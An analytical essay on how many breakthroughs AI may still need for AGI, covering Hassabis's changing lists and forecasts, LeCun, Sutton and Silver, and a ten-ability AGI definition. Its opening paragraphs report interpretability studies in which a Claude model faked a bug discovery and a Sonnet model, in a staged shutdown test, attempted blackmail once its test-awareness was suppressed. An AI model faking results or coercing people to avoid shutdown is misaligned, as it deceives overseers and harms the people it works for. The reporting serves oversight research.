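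The J-lens can show signs of deception before they appear in a model's text. In one internal session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug it had been asked to look for, so it inserted one and decided to present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before its text contained any word related to deception. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 trials, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. Removing the model's internal directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced that figure to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, although it still declined in most cases.

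The lens takes little enough compute to check large numbers of transcripts, but Gurnee and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for oversight. It may miss a plan that involves a concept with no single word for it. More seriously, well-practised behaviour such as line breaking can bypass the J-space, so a harmful habit might too if training had reinforced it often enough. Outsiders usually can't use such a tool on commercial models because it requires access to the weights. But they can read the messages between parts if the builders used text and kept the log.

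## How many breakthroughs are missing, and how one could tell

Systems that combine language, perception and agency still have weaknesses that adding cameras and tool calls doesn't fix. They learn little that lasts, they often fail to use good predictions, and the robots they control can't reliably seal a plastic bag. Anyone who claims that one or two breakthroughs would fix these weaknesses needs to define "breakthrough" in a way that allows the number to be proved wrong.

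### A definition that allows a wrong answer

A missing breakthrough can be defined as a method that leading systems don't use today and that developers need to reach a stated capability by a stated date, even if they add as much compute, data and engineering as they can.

Continual learning needs a test, such as giving the landlord's assistant 100 corrections over a year and requiring it to apply at least 95 of them correctly in new situations without doing worse on its earlier tests. If it passes by taking better notes, continual learning needed no breakthrough. If it still applies only 60 correctly despite ten times the compute and much better software for handling notes, a method is probably missing.

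Once a system passes, developers can also check whether a new method was a breakthrough by removing it, spending the same budget on everything else and seeing whether the system still passes. Knowledge insulation, which protects a robot's language model from a new action expert's errors, would not count as a breakthrough for clearing tables. Physical Intelligence's older model reached similar performance with 7.5 times as many training steps, so insulation reduced the training needed but wasn't necessary. It would count if nobody could have afforded those extra steps, which is why the definition needs a deadline and a limit on spending.

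A method can already exist and still be missing from leading systems. For example, Lin and colleagues published sparse memory finetuning in 2025. If developers built it into a leading model and found that nothing else produced lasting skills, it would count as one of the breakthroughs missing in 2026.

The count also depends on how people divide up the gaps. Each new method closes some of them, and the number of missing breakthroughs is the fewest new methods needed to close all the gaps that scale and engineering leave open. Hassabis named four gaps in January 2026: continual learning, memory, efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. The table shows how the count changes under different assumptions about these four.

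| Assumption | Missing breakthroughs |
|---|---|
| Better engineering closes all four | 0 |
| One method for lasting learning also fixes memory and context; planning improves with scale | 1 |
| The same, but planning needs its own method | 2 |
| Each gap needs its own method | 4 |
| The same, but continual learning needs separate methods for facts, for skills and for keeping the other parts compatible | 6 |

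Two researchers could agree about every test result to date and still choose different rows.

### What Hassabis has listed

Three transcripts show how Hassabis's answer has changed. The earliest is from Kantrowitz's 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, followed by another interview with Kantrowitz in January 2026 and a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026). The table includes only his direct answers about what is missing and the forecast he gave each time.

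| | January 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning in general | Long-term reasoning | Long-term reasoning |
| Planning | Hierarchical planning | Long-term planning | – |
| Memory | Long-term memory | Better memory, more efficient context windows | Some aspects of memory |
| Continual learning | – | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency across tasks | Yes | – | Yes |
| Inventing scientific hypotheses | Yes | – | – |
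| Breakthroughs needed | No number | Probably one or two | At most one or two, with even odds that none is needed |
| Time to AGI | 3 to 5 years | 5 to 10 years | Around 2030 |

Hassabis added continual learning to his list in 2026 and narrowed reasoning to long-term reasoning. He left out consistency and later named it again. He also stopped listing inventing hypotheses, but in January 2026 he made it part of his definition of AGI instead. A dash therefore doesn't mean that he considers a gap closed. He didn't mention planning in his April answer, but Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports that he named it in New Delhi in February. He named it again in May, together with memory and an understanding of the physical world, in an interview summarised in *2030年AGI倒數計時？* by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網.

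Hassabis used the phrase "one or two" in both January and April, but his claim was weaker in April. In January, when pushed, he leaned towards thinking at least one big innovation was necessary. In April, one or two was the most he expected, and he put the odds that any was needed at about 50-50. If one and two are equally likely when any is needed, his expected number in April was 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

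Hassabis's forecasts changed much more than his list of what is missing. In January 2025 he expected AGI between 2028 and 2030, and in January 2026 he expected it between 2031 and 2036. In May 2026 he told a Stanford audience that it would arrive around 2030, give or take a year, according to a transcript published by McDowell (2026). By October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, compares the January and May forecasts in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave in January and concludes that nobody will build it this decade.

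The list of gaps evidently doesn't determine the forecast. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that agents and tool use had become useful in people's work that year, and that several developments he had expected later were coming together. Tom's Guide reports that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously, so the dates he gives in public may serve a purpose besides prediction.

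### New ideas or more scale

The reasoning gap has narrowed the most since the first list. A Google DeepMind model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). Much of the progress came from reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct answers after long written reasoning. OpenAI released o1, an early model of this kind, in September 2024. If the count starts in January 2024, the method was new and probably counts as a breakthrough. But leading developers already had it by January 2025, when Hassabis still listed reasoning as missing, and the later gains came from scaling and refining it. In his April talk, he said today's reasoning models bring back ideas from AlphaGo, which would make even o1 partly an old idea at a new scale.

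AI models still have gaps in their reasoning. Hassabis likes to play chess against Gemini and read its reasoning. Sometimes the model considers a move, recognises it as a blunder, fails to find anything better and plays it anyway. He suspects that models lack a kind of introspection, but adds that "one or two tweaks" might be enough to fix such gaps. If so, this gap wouldn't count as a missing breakthrough.

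Notes, searchable stores and compaction let a model with fixed weights work on longer tasks, but they have not solved the problem of memory. Hassabis estimates that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video, so a month of continuous video would take about 2.2 billion tokens. Even a system that stored all of it perfectly would have to find the few seconds relevant to its next decision, and he considers the resources needed for that search a reason to look for new ideas.

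Agents can now finish longer tasks, mainly through known methods such as more reinforcement learning on tool use and better harnesses. This is the best recent precedent for closing a gap without a breakthrough, although the evidence comes mostly from tasks whose results software can check.

### If only engineering is left

The most optimistic answer is that nothing fundamental is missing. On this view, a language model is like a brilliant person who can't form new memories or stay on task, and developers already have rough versions of the abilities it lacks. The argument from human psychology also suggests this view.

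Training is the obvious difficulty, because an agent that has to finish a month-long project before it earns a reward will learn very slowly. People avoid this problem by working out which small skill they lack, practising it and combining it with others. An agent could do the same, and companies that hope to save on wages have a strong incentive to pay for developing one that does. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* also finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

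The 2026 results support this position on staying on task. Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, and OpenAI's agents completed much more research work in October than in March.

They support it less on learning. O'Neill and colleagues' model forgot many of its new facts, which it should have retained if fine-tuning could already supply lasting knowledge. A larger model might do better. Developers have also known for years that memory was a problem and had strong reasons to solve it, so the fact that they haven't fully solved it is some evidence that the work isn't routine. The comparison with a forgetful genius doesn't indicate whether each missing piece would take two years or twenty.

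### Why Hassabis stops at two

Hassabis bases his position partly on the record of existing methods. He told Y Combinator that large-scale pre-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and step-by-step reasoning would be part of the final architecture, because they had already proved too capable to be a dead end. This is hard to reconcile with the headline of Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest to say that ChatGPT is a dead-end*, which relays a January 2026 report in the Times of India. In the transcript from the same month, Hassabis rejects LeCun's view that large foundation models are a dead end.

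The other argument is that several gaps may have a single cause. Continual learning, memory and the wasteful use of context all depend on what a system keeps from its experience. The hippocampus, the subject of Hassabis's doctoral thesis, helps the brain integrate new knowledge into old. The brain does some of this during sleep by replaying important episodes. DeepMind borrowed the idea for DQN, its 2013 program for Atari games, which learned partly by replaying stored experience. A method that selected the right experiences and trained them into an LLM without damaging its other knowledge might close all three gaps. It might also help agents finish whole tasks, which Hassabis thinks they fail to do partly because they can't adapt to the setting they work in.

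This makes a small number plausible, but it doesn't justify an upper limit. An upper limit requires a complete list, and Hassabis introduced his list in January with the words "things like". Planning and inventing hypotheses have no obvious connection to memory. Neither does consistency, at least as he explained it in New Delhi. According to Sharma, he said that human experts, unlike AI systems, don't usually fail at simpler versions of problems in their own field. A model could make such mistakes even if it remembered everything.

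Cursor's programming model already learns from its users through ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives some support to the other half of his bet, that existing methods might be enough. But the model couldn't learn the landlord's correction from a single remark.

### Six old problems

A more sceptical list contains six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Hierarchical planning means breaking a goal into subgoals and those into smaller steps. For example, making a sandwich requires getting bread, which requires walking to the kitchen while avoiding obstacles. Data efficiency means learning from few examples, and generalisation means coping with situations unlike those in training.

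The best argument for this position is that these problems have remained unsolved through several generations of much faster computers. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989 and were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. A short forecast also requires all six problems to be solved in time. Even if each had an 80% chance of being solved within five years, and these outcomes were independent, the chance of solving all six would be 0.8⁶, or 26%.

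The six problems probably aren't independent. Better prediction from video could improve planning and reduce the amount of robot data needed. If a single advance solved all six, the chance would be 80%. The table shows that AI systems generally have now made progress on at least one of the six, though some versions of this argument say that language models have made none.

| Problem | Progress | What remains |
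|---|---|---|
| Learning from video | V-JEPA 2 learned from internet video and then controlled a robot arm after less than 62 hours of robot data | Reliable predictions more than a short way ahead |
| Generalisation | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with the minimal harness | Open-ended settings, and new movements for robots |
| Data efficiency | A small Gemini Robotics model adapts to a new robot with typically fewer than 200 examples | It needs enormous amounts of earlier training |
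| Hierarchical planning | Agents can divide up and finish some tasks that take people hours | Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only a fifth of OSWorld 2.0 |
| Reliability | GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of document questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI | The best agent scored 12% on SemiAnalysis's long professional tasks |
| Continual learning | Sparse updates to a model's memory greatly reduced forgetting | Lasting skills from a few experiences |

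Progress in the first two rows shows that a problem can remain on a list for decades and then be solved quickly. It doesn't show that scale alone solves such problems, because much of that progress came from new training methods or new ways of preserving a model's reasoning. Of the six, continual learning has the strongest case for needing a new method, because making a model with fixed weights bigger doesn't help it retain information from last week.

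### Starting from a different foundation

LeCun thinks the foundation itself is missing. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued in Paris in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The comparison is attractive because a child takes in so much visual data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes deliver two megabytes a second, she has received roughly 115 terabytes, equivalent to about 29 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each.

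The calculation treats every byte as equally informative, but a second of looking at a wall adds little to the second before it. It is also as much a reason to add video to an existing model as to replace that model. LeCun's case for a new architecture depends more on JEPA's principle of predicting representations instead of pixels. V-JEPA 2 outperformed Cosmos on the robot arm, which supports the principle. But Google's robots, which build on language models, have handled a much wider range of tasks.

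LeCun also argues that people show intelligence by solving new problems without training for them, not by accumulating knowledge or skill. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he used this argument in May to deny that current LLMs are intelligent. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this ability, and Astra's score in September is evidence against the strict version of his claim. He could still reply that two-dimensional games with fixed rules are a small part of what a child deals with.

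Transformer separates two bets that LeCun combines, one on the world model an agent carries and the other on how the agent learns. Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, mostly emphasize learning. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that human data can improve AI only up to a point. They want agents that learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations, act through their own sensors and controls, and receive rewards based on what happens in the environment instead of a person's opinion. The agents would also plan in whatever terms work best, even if these don't resemble human thought.

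DeepMind's game-playing programs give mixed evidence on whether AI systems need to learn from human data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had started from them. AlphaStar, which played the far more complex video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, then improved by playing against copies of itself. Human data may hold a system back in a game with simple rules and a clear winner, but it may be the only practical way to start when random actions almost never succeed.

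AI systems also still need a great deal of experience to learn. Transformer compares 50 hours of supervised driving, enough to qualify a teenager in Florida for a licence, with more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager covers 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice. This ratio leaves out the years she spent learning how objects and people move before she first drove.

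Hassabis offers a reason why language models have come further than this camp expected. In the Stanford transcript, McDowell records Hassabis's surprise that a system could learn language from the internet without acting in the world. Hassabis suggests that language contains more information about the world than linguists thought, and that the people who rate a model's answers pass on a little of their own experience. Developers now also train language models on the results of the models' own actions, such as whether a program they wrote passes its tests. This brings the models closer to what Sutton and Silver want, though they still start from human text. A direct test would give the same computing budget to a system that uses no human data and one that starts from human data, then compare them on work outside games.

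### Ten abilities and the weakest one

Lists of gaps leave open how much each one matters. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors published in October 2025, tries to put numbers on them. It defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The tests follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard map of human cognitive abilities, and divide the total score equally among ten:

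- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics;
- on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed;
- visual and auditory processing;
- storing long-term memories and retrieving them.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so the whole improvement came from the other nine abilities.

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest component. Their total doesn't express this, because it is the average

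S = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀) / 10,

where each a is the score on one ability. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero for storage gets 90%, which looks close to AGI. They point out that such a system would have a kind of amnesia. A geometric mean,

(a₁ × a₂ × … × a₁₀)^(1/10),

would give it zero, as would simply taking the lowest score. The average suits a collection of separate tasks that each need one ability. The other two are better for a job that needs all ten, such as managing a building for a year.

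One objection is that tools can stand in for a missing ability, just as a forgetful building manager is competent if she keeps a good notebook. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such substitutes "capability contortions". A long context window can hide a lack of lasting memory, and web search can hide a model's tendency to invent facts when it retrieves them from its weights.

Experiments on memory suggest that both sides are partly right. A searchable store greatly helped a frozen model with difficult tasks, but changing the weights worked better than written instructions for learning weak trends. Because the claim about joined parts concerns the whole system, the most relevant test would score the system with its tools. Testers could then remove the tools one at a time to see which abilities the system loses without each.

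### Same gaps, different numbers

Researchers who disagree about how many breakthroughs are needed agree on much of what is missing. Hassabis, Sutton, Silver and Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini programme, all want systems that keep learning from experience. Their counts can differ because they have different targets. According to The Decoder, Vinyals says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. Someone who only wants an assistant that can do most office work would not need it to make scientific breakthroughs, but Hassabis's definition of AGI requires a system able to devise something like general relativity.

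Physical skill, which Hassabis's definition also includes, can change the count in the same way. *A Definition of AGI* leaves movement and touch out of its ten abilities. If robots need a new way of learning from touch, meeting Hassabis's definition will take one more breakthrough than meeting the paper's, even if everyone agrees about what robots need.

Researchers may also disagree about who will find the missing methods. One who expects AI agents to find them might say that people need no further breakthroughs, while another who expects people to find the same methods counts two. Both expect the same number of new methods, but the likely wait is very different. If people would need ten years to find a method and agents made the search five times as fast, it would take two years.

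Relying on AI agents to find the missing methods could be circular, because inventing new methods may itself be one of the missing abilities. How serious this problem is depends on the gap. Forgetting is easy to measure, so agents could try thousands of ways of updating a model and keep whichever preserves the most old knowledge while teaching the new. There is no similar measure of whether a scientific question is fruitful, and models did badly at METR's similarly open task of designing new AI evaluations.
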